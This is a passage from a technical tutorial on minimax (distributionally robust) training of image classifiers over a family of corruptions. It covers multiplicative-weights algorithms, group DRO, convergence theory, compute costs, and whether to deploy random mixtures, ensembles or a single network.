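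Hu and colleagues also showed that, with a single hidden number, fixed weights can reach the whole front only if the signs of some of the ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. For k tasks with randomly drawn ideal predictions, the probability of this shrinks roughly like 2 to the power of minus k². The result covers only linear networks with either one hidden number or one fewer than the number of tasks. Their networks also predict different quantities from the same input, whereas corruptions change the input and keep the label. The result shows that even a very simple network can have a front with hollows, but it doesn't establish how common they are in a large digit reader.

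### When minimax training amounts to reweighting

Słowik and Bottou study distributionally robust optimisation, which means minimising the worst expected loss over a family of data distributions. Here, each corruption gives one distribution. For a finite family with smooth losses, they prove that at any local minimum of the largest loss, some fixed weighted average of the losses has zero gradient.

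At a minimum of the largest loss, some weighted average of the corruptions' gradients must be zero. Otherwise, there would be a direction in which all the losses fall, and a small step that way would lower the largest loss. The same argument works with only the corruptions that are tied for worst, so the others can have zero weight.

With convex losses, a flat point is always a minimum, and minimax training is then equivalent to ordinary training with the right weights. Without convexity, a flat point can also be the top of a hill. Słowik and Bottou give the example of

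L_1(x) = tanh(1 + x) and L_2(x) = tanh(1 − x)

plus a tiny multiple of x² in each, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The worst loss is lowest at x = 0, where both are about 0.76. The equal average is flat there, as the theorem requires, but it is at a local maximum. At x = 2 the losses are about 1.00 and −0.76, for an average of only 0.12. Gradient descent on the average therefore moves away from the minimax point, to one side or the other, and changing the weights doesn't help because both losses curve downwards at x = 0. This point is the smooth counterpart of network R.

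Słowik and Bottou expect the problem to disappear in practice when networks are large. They cite evidence that training tends to follow paths along which the loss is flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few, and where the individual losses curve upwards, so does any weighted average of them. They conclude that minimax training is practically equivalent to training on a well-chosen mixture, but concede that more evidence is needed to say so definitively. The robot-arm experiment doesn't contradict them, since its network was as small as possible.

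They also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of a minimax problem in which the trainer subtracts from each loss its value at that point. In the quadratic example, x = 0.8 minimises the larger of L_1 − 0.64 and L_2 − 0.16. Equal averaging therefore gives the same answer as a minimax rule that tolerates a loss four times as high on corruption 1 as on corruption 2, even though the trainer never chose that tolerance.

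The trainer still doesn't know the right weights in advance, because they depend on the network, the list of corruptions and any constants subtracted from the losses. But the equivalence suggests a check after a minimax run. The trainer can fix the resulting weights, train an ordinary network with them, and see whether the worst loss is just as low.

### The case for plain averaging

A network that can fit every corruption doesn't have to trade one off against another during training. Once its loss is close to zero on every training image under every corruption, the mean and maximum losses are also close to zero, however the corruptions are weighted. Słowik and Bottou make this point and add that performance then depends on regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Ruchte (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, similarly argues that task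 losses don't compete when a single model is expressive enough. The network can still do worse on some corruptions than others when tested on new images.

The best evidence for plain averaging comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as recognising objects in a street and judging how far away they are. Many methods rescale or alter the tasks' gradients during training to stop some tasks from crowding out others. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with minimising the sum of the losses. The tests covered pairs of overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. When every method used standard regularisation, none consistently beat the plain sum, which also needed much less compute.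 On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the other methods took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the elaborate methods looked better in earlier work because they act as regularisers. Several of them can stop before fully minimising the training losses, which reduces overfitting much as ending training early does. In the unregularised experiment on faces, training on the plain sum of the losses quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, so conflict between tasks did not limit it.

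In a related result, Xin and colleagues found that a tuned average matched or beat more elaborate methods in translation. For models translating English into French and Chinese, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and plotted the losses on the two languages against each other. The elaborate methods all fell on the same curve as these fixed mixtures. When French was paired with Romanian, which had about 600,000 training examples to French's 41 million, an uneven fixed mixture was best for both languages on new text. The elaborate methods ended up weighting the two languages almost equally and did worse.

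They also offer an explanation for the conflicting claims in the literature. Trying a different small set of learning rates (the size of the training steps) changed their results six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with different random numbers. A new method can therefore seem better just because its authors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

In a later reply, Gama and Grassi argue that plain averaging had done well partly because the test problems were easy to balance. When two tasks were alike, such as reading the left and right of two overlapping digits, most of the elaborate methods settled on weights near one half each, which is close to plain averaging. On street scenes with two tasks, the method they tested had no clear advantage over the plain sum. It did better than the plain sum when they added a third task, and its advantage grew when they raised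 the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Even then, carefully chosen fixed weights remained competitive.

There is some evidence against fixed weights too. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that adaptive weights beat 100 fixed settings on a census dataset. However, the method applied both the adaptive and the fixed weights to gradients it had already altered to remove conflicts, so the experiment didn't test ordinary averaging.

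It is uncertain how much of this carries over to corruptions. Corruptions share their labels and their loss function, which makes them more alike than most sets of tasks and favours plain averaging. But many of the comparisons scored methods by their average over tasks. For example, Kurin and colleagues report mean accuracy over the 40 attributes in the face data, so a method that improved the worst attribute while slightly worsening the others would have looked no better. The two-language curves of Xin and colleagues are more relevant because they show both losses, so a trainer could pick the minimax point from them.

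But searching for that point soon becomes impractical as the number of corruptions grows. Xin and colleagues trained 54 networks for each curve, to cover nine mixtures at six learning rates. If the weights on the corruptions vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible settings for two corruptions, 1,001 for five and almost two million for 15. For more than a few corruptions, the trainer needs a method that adjusts these weights during training.

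## Running minimax training with an ordinary training procedure

Chen and colleagues find the corruption weights by playing a repeated game. In each round, an adversary chooses the weights and a learner trains a network with them. The adversary then puts more weight on the corruptions that the networks have performed badly on so far. For five corruptions, this might take 50 training runs, far fewer than trying every mixture would take.

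### The algorithm

The learner is a training oracle: any ordinary training procedure that takes corruption weights and returns a network with a low weighted loss. The trainer picks a number of rounds T and a step size η, and keeps a running total U_i of the losses on each corruption, starting from zero. Round t then has three steps:

1. Set the corruption weights w_t[i] in proportion to exp(η × U_i), scaled so that they add up to one.
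2. Call the training oracle with these weights to get a network θ_t.
3. Measure the losses L_1(θ_t), …, L_m(θ_t) and add them to the totals.

The procedure outputs all T networks, each chosen with probability 1/T. Step 1 is called the multiplicative weights rule because each round multiplies a corruption's weight by exp(η × its latest loss) before rescaling. All loss totals are zero in the first round, so the corruptions have equal weight and the first network is the average-trained baseline.

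To see the rule on its own, suppose four corruptions have the same losses in every round, whatever network the oracle returns. With T = 50 and the step size that Chen and colleagues recommend, about 0.118, the weights develop like this:

| Loss in every round | Weight at the start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
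| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

In a real run, the losses change with the weights. As the fourth corruption gains weight, the oracle emphasizes it more in training, its loss falls, and its weight grows more slowly or shrinks.

The algorithm also works for the three networks for which every fixed weighting failed. P has losses of 0 and 1 on the two corruptions, Q has 1 and 0, and R has 0.6 on both. With equal weights, P and Q tie at 0.5. If the oracle returns P, corruption 2 has the larger total loss and so gets the larger weight, and the oracle returns Q next. Both totals are then 1, the weights are equal again, and the cycle repeats. The oracle never returns R, and the output amounts to the coin toss between P and Q.

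### Why it works

The guarantee rests on an assumption about the oracle. A training oracle is α-approximate if, for any corruption weights w, it returns a network θ with

Σ_i w[i] L_i(θ) ≤ α × (the lowest weighted loss of any network)

An exact oracle has α = 1. If the lowest possible weighted loss is 0.10, an oracle with α = 1.5 may return a network with a loss of up to 0.15.

Let τ be the lowest worst-case loss of any single network. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues states that if all losses lie between 0 and 1, the oracle is α-approximate and η = √(ln m / 2T), then the output satisfies

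max_i (average of L_i over the T networks) ≤ ατ + √(2 ln m / T)

For m = 4 and T = 50, the additive term is about 0.235. It shrinks slowly, so reaching 0.05 takes about 1,110 rounds.

In the proof, M is the left-hand side and A_t is the weighted loss in round t, Σ_i w_t[i] L_i(θ_t). The proof has three steps.

1. Some network has a worst-case loss of τ. Its loss on every corruption is at most τ, so its weighted loss is at most τ for any weights. The lowest weighted loss in each round is therefore at most τ too.
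2. The oracle comes within a factor α of that lowest loss, so A_t ≤ ατ in every round, and the average of the A_t is also at most ατ.
3. M exceeds the average of the A_t by at most √(2 ln m / T). Adding this to step 2 gives the theorem.

The third step needs the most justification. M is the average loss the adversary would have caused by putting all the weight on the single worst corruption from the start, and the average of the A_t is the average loss it actually caused. The difference is the adversary's regret. Multiplicative weights keep this regret small for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, even though the adversary sets the weights before seeing the next network.

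Chen and colleagues take the regret bound from earlier work, but the derivation is short. Let Z be the sum of exp(η × U_i) over all corruptions. Z starts at m, because every total is zero. The worst corruption's total ends at T × M, so Z ends at exp(ηTM) or more. In round t, Z grows by the factor Σ_i w_t[i] exp(η L_i(θ_t)). For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma puts this factor at no more than exp(ηA_t + η²/8). Multiplying the factors for all T rounds, taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

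M ≤ (average of the A_t) + ln m / (ηT) + η/8

The second term grows as the step size η shrinks, because the adversary then takes more rounds to concentrate on the worst corruption. The third grows with η, because the adversary then reacts too strongly to the latest losses. At the recommended η, the two terms add up to 0.250 for m = 4 and T = 50. This is a sixteenth more than the value in the theorem, which hardly matters. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / T), four times the recommended value. This step size halves the additive term to about 0.118, and 278 rounds are then enough to reduce it to 0.05.

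The first step of the proof also works with a random mixture of networks in place of the single best one. Chen and colleagues use this to show that the same bound holds relative to the best mixture. In the example with P, Q and R, the bound is then relative to 0.5 instead of 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also prove a second bound, which is better when some network does well on every corruption. In the published version, the worst expected loss is at most α(1 + η)τ + ln m / (ηT) for any η. With an exact oracle, τ = 0.05, 50 rounds, four corruptions and η = 0.5, this bound is 0.13, while the first is 0.285.

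### Where practice departs from the theorem

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a digit classifier's losses don't stay between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. In the MNIST experiments of Chen and colleagues, even the best method had a worst expected loss above 1. Keeping every predicted probability at or above 0.01 caps the loss at about 4.6. The theorem applies once the losses are divided by 4.6, but the additive term for 50 rounds is then 1.08 in the original units, nearly half the loss of a network that guesses uniformly. The bound therefore has little practical use.

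The trainer can do better by measuring the regret after the run. The algorithm has already recorded every network's loss on every corruption and the weights in every round, so M and the average of the A_t are easy to calculate. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof need no upper limit on the losses, so M is at most ατ plus the measured regret even if some losses exceed 1. The limit of 1 is needed only to give a guarantee before the run.

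The assumption about the oracle is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues say they have no guarantee for neural network training and assume that stochastic gradient descent comes within a factor α of the best network. Checking this would require knowing the lowest weighted loss that any network can reach. A trainer can find evidence against a small α. For example, if the oracle returned a network with a weighted loss of 0.10 and a second run with the same weights on the corruptions reaches 0.08, α is at least 1.25. But failing to find a better network doesn't prove that there isn't one.

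A factor is also an awkward measure when losses are close to zero, since 0.002 is twice 0.001 although the difference is tiny. Chen and colleagues note that the results also hold for an oracle with an additive error. If the oracle always returns a solution whose weighted loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the final bound rises by 0.01.

The theorem's guarantee is better supported in the social-network application, where it relies on no untested assumption. The oracle there is a greedy algorithm that adds one person at a time, and it provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible spread for any weighting of the graphs.

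### Two ways to train on weighted corruptions

An ordinary training program needs only a small change to use corruption weights. Chen and colleagues tried two versions. The Hybrid method applies one corruption to each training image, choosing corruption i with probability w_t[i]. With the weights after ten rounds in the table, a batch of 100 images contains on average 40 with the fourth corruption and 18 with the first. The Composite method makes all m corrupted versions of every image in the batch, runs the same network on each, and minimises the weighted sum of the m losses.

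The Hybrid and Composite methods have the same gradient on average, because the expected loss of a randomly corrupted image is the weighted sum of the per-corruption losses. The Composite gradient is less noisy, since it doesn't depend on which corruption each image received, but it requires more computation. Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units for 500 steps per round, using 100 images per step. The Hybrid method therefore processed 50,000 corrupted images per round, slightly less than one pass through the 55,000 training images, while the Composite method, with four corruptions, processed 200,000. The Composite method reached a lower worst-case loss, but some of that advantage may come from the extra computation.

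The Hybrid method changes only the data, so it works with a training program that the trainer can't modify. The Composite method needs access to the loss function. It also needs about m times as much memory for each batch, unless the program processes the versions one after another and adds up their gradients.

### How quickly the weights should change

The theorem's step size falls in proportion to T^(−0.5). Chen and colleagues also tried a slower decline, in proportion to T^(−0.1). With four corruptions and 50 rounds, this raises η from 0.118 to about 0.56. The larger step gave lower worst-case losses with both methods. They tried no other values.

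Their explanation is that the weights settle. In all their experiments the weights started equal, moved towards a stable set of values that was the same in independent runs, and then barely changed. With a larger step the weights settle sooner, so fewer of the T networks come from rounds with poor weights. The regret bound derived above agrees with the experiment, since at η = 0.56 its additive term is 0.120, close to its minimum of 0.118.

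In the one-weight network from the previous section, the losses were x² and 4(x − 1)², and the right weight on corruption 1 was 2/3. With both losses divided by four to keep them between 0 and 1, 50 rounds at η = 0.118 raise that weight from 0.5 to only about 0.61, while 50 rounds at η = 0.471 bring it within 0.002 of 2/3.

A large fixed step isn't safe when the run is much longer, because the η/8 term doesn't shrink with more rounds. Plotting the weights is an easy check. If they are still drifting in one direction at the end, the step was too small or the run too short. If they swing back and forth, either the step is too large or, as with P and Q, no single network balances the corruptions at any weights.

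### Corruptions with a continuous setting

A rotation can have any angle and a blur any width, so a list of m corruptions is sometimes an approximation. Chen and colleagues extend their algorithm to a corruption with one or more settings v that can take any value in a convex set. The adversary now picks one value of v per round instead of a set of weights, using projected gradient ascent. After each round, it computes how the new network's loss changes with v and adds this slope to a running total. The next v is η times the total, or the nearest permitted value if that falls outside the set.

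If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of v, the additive term in the bound becomes D√(2/T), where D is the largest distance of any permitted setting from zero and T is the number of rounds. For a single setting between 0 and 1, D is 1, so the term is 0.2 after 50 rounds.

The result requires the loss to be concave in v, meaning that its slope never increases as v increases. Many real corruptions probably violate this. For example, a few degrees of rotation hardly affect a digit reader's loss, larger angles raise it steeply, and beyond some point it levels off, so the curve is S-shaped. The method also needs the slope of the loss with respect to v. If the corruption is a black box, the trainer has to estimate the slope by running the corruption at two nearby settings.

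A fine grid avoids both problems. Angles from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps give 61 corruptions, and the original algorithm needs no assumption about how the loss varies between them. Because the bound depends on m only through its logarithm, the additive term for 50 rounds rises from 0.235 with four corruptions to 0.41 with 61. If the loss changes by at most 0.02 per degree, the loss at any angle between two grid points is at most 0.01 higher than at the nearest grid point. The main drawback is having to measure 61 losses after every round.

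### Adjusting the weights within one training run

Fifty training runs are affordable for a small digit reader but not for a large network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a single network and updated the weights along with it. Their method is group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, and they designed it for groups within a data set, such as waterbirds photographed on land. With a corruption family in place of the groups, each step of the online update goes as follows:

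1. Draw one corruption g, with all m equally likely, and apply it to a small batch of images.
2. Multiply the corruption weight w_g by exp(η_w × the batch's loss), where η_w is the step size for the weights, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the batch's loss, with its length multiplied by the new w_g.

Suppose there are four corruptions with equal weights, η_w is 0.01, and a batch from one corruption has a loss of 2. That corruption's weight is multiplied by about 1.02 and, after rescaling, rises from 0.25 to 0.254. This change is small, but such changes can add up over the thousands of steps in a training run.

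Corruption models make this easier than it was for Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures. A program can apply each corruption to as many images as necessary.

Drawing the corruptions uniformly wastes some computation on those with little weight, since their batches barely change the network. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, instead drew one corruption per step according to the current weights when they trained on damaged MNIST digits. The gradient steps then don't need to be scaled down by the weights. But a corruption with a high weight is now drawn more often, so its weight can also grow more often. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of drawing that corruption corrects for this on average, but the correction is very noisy for rarely drawn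 corruptions. Updating the weights from all m losses, measured on a small validation set every few hundred steps, avoids the problem.

Cycling can harm a single run, although it did not harm the T-round algorithm. When the oracle alternated between P and Q, the algorithm's output included both networks equally often. In a single run, the network may similarly improve on one corruption while getting worse on the other, then reverse once the weights have shifted. The final network then depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues point out in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) that plain gradient descent–ascent, which alternates steps between the two sides of the game, can fail to converge even in very simple games.

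Feoktistov and colleagues counter this in two ways. They use a form of negative momentum, in which each update uses the latest gradient plus a multiple of its change since the previous step, which damps the swings. They also add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving the corruption weights away from a starting distribution, usually equal weights. For fixed losses, the penalised weights settle in proportion to exp(L_i / λ), where L_i is the loss on corruption i. With losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the last corruption gets a weight of 0.38 at λ = 1 and 0.99 at λ = 0.1. For the network itself, they replace the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step length for each network weight.

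Nouiehed and colleagues tested a similar penalty on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, by minimising the largest loss over three kinds of garment. They trained with Adam from 50 random starting points and tested on 1,000 pictures of each kind. In the worst category, ordinary training classified an average of 683 pictures correctly and minimax training 712. Adding the penalty to minimax training raised the average to 734, even though the penalty pulls the weights back towards equality.

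### What theory guarantees for a single run

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their update converges when the losses are convex, and for neural networks they rely on experiments. Results for non-convex losses only bound the number of gradient computations needed to reach a stationary point, where no small change to the network helps much. Such a point may be far from the best network.

Even defining a stationary point takes some care, because the largest of several losses has kinks. In the one-weight example, the slope of the larger loss jumps from −8/3 to 4/3 at the minimax point x = 2/3 without passing through zero, so an algorithm that waits for a small slope would never stop. There are two common ways around this:

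- Optimisation stationarity replaces the largest loss with a version that has its kinks rounded off, called the Moreau envelope, and asks for a small slope there.
- Game stationarity looks at the network and the corruption weights together. The weighted loss must have a small gradient with respect to the network, and shifting the weights must offer the adversary almost no gain. In the example, x = 2/3 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 satisfies this exactly.

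The number of gradient computations a method needs depends on the tolerance ε, which is how far from exactly stationary the result may be. Nouiehed and colleagues took several steps on the weights for every step on the network, and needed on the order of ε^(−3.5) gradient computations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a form of game stationarity. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, list the earlier guarantees for single-loop methods, which update both sides at every step. For optimisation stationarity, the guarantee for gradient descent–ascent with a separate step size for each side was ε^(−6), and a smoothed version improved this to ε^(−4). With an exponent of −6, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on gradient computations by 64.

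With the method Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, computation grows as ε^(−3) for optimisation stationarity and as ε^(−2.5) for game stationarity, where ε is the tolerance. Halving ε therefore multiplies the computation by eight in the first case and by about 5.7 in the second. Zhang and colleagues also construct problems on which no method in a broad class of gradient methods can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

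The method adds a penalty for moving the network away from a reference point. Each iteration takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them for the real step. Momentum speeds up the updates to the corruption weights, and the reference point then moves part of the way towards the new network. Earlier methods with comparable exponents required nested loops because they solved the penalised problem almost completely before moving the reference point.

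Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods on a small MNIST problem with exactly the structure of a corruption family. They took 20 digits, made ten fixed versions of each, and used one set of ten weights shared by all the digits. The network had 11,978 parameters. The table shows how much computation four of the methods needed to bring the game-stationarity measure down to 0.01.

| Method | Gradient computations | Seconds |
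|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent–ascent | 9,725 | 140.8 |
| Best earlier nested method (Minimax-PPA) | 6,882 | 95.5 |
| New method | 6,099 | 71.7 |
| New method with a warm-up phase | 4,807 | 58.1 |

The warm-up phase keeps the reference point fixed for the first few iterations. With this phase, the new method used half as many gradient computations as plain gradient descent–ascent. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the gap between the exponents. The times come from single runs, and the experiment measured only training speed, not accuracy on new digits.

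The theory also does not fully match everyday training. Each gradient computation covers all the images under all the corruptions (200 pictures here), whereas ordinary training uses small random batches. The proofs assume smooth losses, but the network in the experiment contains units whose output has a kink.

Feoktistov and colleagues' proof covers random batches and the Adam step. Their bound on total computation is on the order of ε^(−4), but it applies to the penalised problem and can grow as fast as λ^(−4) as the penalty weakens, so halving λ may multiply the bound by 16. With equal starting weights and m corruptions, the penalised objective is within λ ln m of the true worst-case loss, or 0.14 for λ = 0.1 and four corruptions. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a trainer who wants the exact minimax answer.

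### Computing cost

The simplest unit of computation is one ordinary training run with one damaged version of each image. The table assumes every run or round has the same number of steps and the same number of original images per step.

| Method | Cost in ordinary runs | 4 corruptions, 50 rounds | 75 corruptions, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rounds, all m versions of each image (Composite) | T × m | 200 | 3,750 |
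| T rounds, one sampled corruption per image (Hybrid) | T | 50 | 50 |
| Single run, all m versions of each image | m | 4 | 75 |
| Single run, sampled corruptions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the short rounds that Chen and colleagues used, 50 rounds amounted to 2.5 million corrupted images for the Hybrid method and 10 million for the Composite method.

The T-round algorithm also has to measure m losses after every round. Running a network without updating it takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same images. Measuring four losses on 5,000 validation images each would add about 13% to the computation for a Hybrid round of 50,000 images. With 75 corruptions it would add 250%, so it would be better to measure on a few hundred images per corruption. A single run mostly avoids this extra computation because it can update the weights from losses already computed for training.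 Feoktistov and colleagues found no significant slowdown compared with AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

The bottom row of the table somewhat understates the compute needed. With 75 corruptions, each one comes up so rarely that a single sampled run may need more steps than an ordinary run. Even a run ten times as long would take a fifth as much compute as 50 Hybrid rounds.

A single run with sampled corruptions is therefore the sensible first choice for any network that takes a lot of compute to train. The T-round algorithm is worth using when training takes little compute, when the trainer can't change the training program, or when the single run keeps alternating between corruptions and the trainer is willing to deploy more than one network.

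## Choosing what to deploy: a random draw, an ensemble or one network

The T-round algorithm produces T networks. For each corruption, it guarantees a limit on their average loss, which is the expected loss of a network drawn from them at random, but any one network may do much worse. The trainer can deploy the random draw, combine the networks' predictions, or look for a single network that is good enough.

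### Why the algorithm doesn't return one network

Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single near-minimax solution is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect training oracle.

Their proof uses the set packing problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Given d sets of elements drawn from a pool of m, the task is to find k sets that have no element in common, where k is less than m/4. The proof turns this into a minimax problem with m losses, one for each element. A solution is a choice of k items, and its losses are the sums of the items' losses. There are two kinds of item:

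- For each loss i there are k "a-items", each adding 1/k to loss i and nothing to the others.
- For each set there is one "b-item", which adds 2/m to the loss of every element in the set and 1/(km) to all the other losses.

The oracle can always do as well without b-items. For any weights, some loss has a weight of at most 1/m, and choosing that loss's k a-items gives a weighted loss of at most 1/m, whereas any k b-items give at least 1/m. But a solution with even one a-item has a loss of at least 1/k, which is more than 4/m, so a single solution must consist entirely of b-items to keep every loss below 4/m.

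If the k chosen sets don't overlap, every loss is below 3/m. If two of them share an element, that element's loss is at least 4/m. An algorithm that always came within 1/m of the best worst-case loss would therefore reveal whether k non-overlapping sets exist. (The theorem as printed gives the margin as k/m, but the proof establishes 1/m.)

With m = 100 and k = 10, the worst loss of the best single solution is either below 0.03 or at least 0.04, and it is hard to tell which. A random mixture is much easier to find. Picking one of the 100 losses at random and choosing its ten a-items gives every loss an expected value of 0.01, although each solution in the mixture makes at least one loss equal to 1.

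This problem rules out a general method for turning a good oracle into a good single solution. Because it is purpose-built, it doesn't show that any particular set of image corruptions is hard.

### Drawing a network at random

The losses below are invented. They describe five networks from a short run with three corruption models, one of which leaves the image clean.

| Network | Clean | Tilt | Noise | Worst |
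|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Random draw (expected) | 0.154 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The guarantee applies to the 0.46 in the last row, which none of the five networks achieves alone. If the system draws a new network for every image, its average loss over many images will be close to the values in the last row. If the trainer instead draws one network and installs it, an office with a noisy scanner may get network 5, which has a loss of 0.70 there.

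From this guarantee, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) show in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* that, with probability at least one half, all m losses of a single drawn network are at most 2m times the bound on the mixture. For the table, that gives a bound of 6 × 0.46 = 2.76, which is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly among ten digits. They also show that the bound can't improve much in general. Suppose each of m classifiers is always wrong on a different one of the m distributions and always right on the rest. A random draw has an expected error of 1/m on every distribution, but each classifier has a worst error of 1.

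The expected loss also depends on when an opponent chooses the corruption. An opponent who must choose before the draw can cause an expected loss of at most 0.46. One who sees the drawn network first can always pick its worst corruption, which gives an expected loss of 0.59, the average of the "Worst" column. Randomising can't help against this second opponent, because the average of several worst-case losses is never below the smallest of them. Always using network 3 limits the loss to 0.50.

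If one drawn network stays in use, the opponent may be able to find its weakness without access to the code, by sending it test images and watching the answers. Drawing a new network for each image prevents this but creates another problem, which Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) describe in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. Even if a randomised filter stops a spam message 99% of the time, a spammer can send many copies. With 100 copies and independent draws, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta add that randomised classifiers are harder to debug and test, and that people may object when the same input gets different answers.

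The system can give identical images the same answer by using a hash function, which turns an image's pixels into a number that looks random but is always the same for that image. The system uses that number to select the network. It runs only one network per image but still has to store every network in the mixture.

Hashing the image to select a network works well when no single image is very common, because the choices average out over many images. If 10% of all inputs are one identical image and the mixture is evenly split on it, any deterministic version can differ from the mixture by five percentage points on some measure of performance. Pixel-for-pixel copies should be rare among scanned digits. But changing one pixel can change the selected network, and a spammer can likewise still get new draws by altering the spacing in a message. Grouping similar inputs before hashing gives some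 protection, but makes the match to the mixture less close.

Larsen and colleagues show that whether a random classifier can be efficiently replaced by a fixed one depends on the labels. In their hardness proof, pairs of distributions contain the same inputs with opposite labels. Tossing a coin gives an error of one half on both. A fixed classifier can match that only by labelling exactly half the inputs in each group positive, and doing this for many overlapping groups at once is NP-hard. For problems with two classes, they give an efficient method that works when each input is labelled the same way in all the distributions. It uses the majority label for inputs that are common and clearly labelled. For each other input, it draws a label at random once and keeps it. Corruption models leave the label unchanged, so this condition should roughly hold as long as the damaged digits remain readable.

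### Averaging the predictions

An ensemble runs all T networks on the same image and averages their ten probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that this keeps the guarantee whenever the loss is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is. Let p_t be the probability that network t gives to the correct digit. Then

−ln( (p_1 + … + p_T) / T ) ≤ ( −ln p_1 − … − ln p_T ) / T

The left side is the ensemble's loss on the image, and the right side is the expected loss of a random draw. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function. If two networks give the correct digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. The ensemble gives it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

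Because the inequality holds for every image, it also holds for the expected loss under every corruption. The ensemble's largest loss is therefore at most the mixture's, so the theorem's bound covers it too. The two losses are equal only if the networks always agree on the probability of the correct digit, and in the MNIST experiments of Chen and colleagues the ensemble's largest loss was far lower. The ensemble also involves no random draw, so the bound on its expected loss holds even if an opponent knows every network before picking the corruption.

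The trainer has to average the networks' predictions, not their weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights usually produces a network that computes a different function.

The guarantee doesn't extend to error rates. Suppose three networks give the correct digit probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and put the rest on the same wrong digit. A random draw is wrong a third of the time. The ensemble gives the correct digit 0.43, so it is always wrong, even though its loss of 0.84 is below the networks' average of 1.11. A low loss still limits the error rate, because whenever the ensemble is wrong, its probability for the correct digit is at most 0.5 and its loss is at least 0.69. If its expected loss under some corruption is 0.1, its error rate there is at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%.

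Combining networks can also upset a balance that the mixture was trained to achieve. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta trained mixtures to have similar true positive rates in a protected group and in the whole population. On test data about law students, replacing the random draw with a weighted vote changed the difference between those rates by up to 0.11, while replacing it with hashing changed the difference by up to 0.03.

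The main drawback of an ensemble is the memory and computation needed to run it. The digit reader with 1,024 hidden units has about 0.8 million weights, so 50 copies have about 41 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. For a large pretrained vision model, 50 forward passes per image would often take too much computation.

### Reducing the mixture to a few networks

The algorithm gives all T networks the same probability, which is rarely the best choice. In their 2018 paper on two-player games, Cotter and colleagues choose the probabilities with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For the minimax problem, the unknowns are a probability p_t for each network and a number v, the largest expected loss:

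minimise v

subject to Σ_t p_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ v for every corruption i, with Σ_t p_t = 1 and every p_t ≥ 0

The equal mixture is one of the permitted choices, so the solution is at least as good as the equal mixture on the losses used. For the five networks in the table, the solution gives network 2 a probability of 0.6 and network 4 a probability of 0.4. The expected losses are 0.168 on clean images, 0.42 on tilt and 0.42 on noise, so the worst is 0.42 instead of 0.46.

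Weighting the corruptions confirms that this is the best possible mixture. With a weight of 0.6 on tilt and 0.4 on noise, networks 2 and 4 each have a weighted loss of 0.42, and the other three have 0.47 or more. Every mixture of the five therefore has a weighted loss of at least 0.42, and its worst loss can't be lower than that. Network 3 has the lowest worst-case loss of any single network but has no probability in the best mixture.

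The solution needs few networks because a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. There are T + 1 unknowns, so at least T + 1 constraints hold with equality at a corner. One is that the probabilities add up to one, and at most m are loss constraints. The rest are constraints p_t ≥ 0, so at least T − m of the probabilities are zero and at most m networks have a nonzero probability. Cotter and colleagues give a limit of m + 1 for their more general problem, which has a separate objective and m constraints. In the example, the loss on clean images is well below v, so only two loss constraints hold with equality and two networks are enough.

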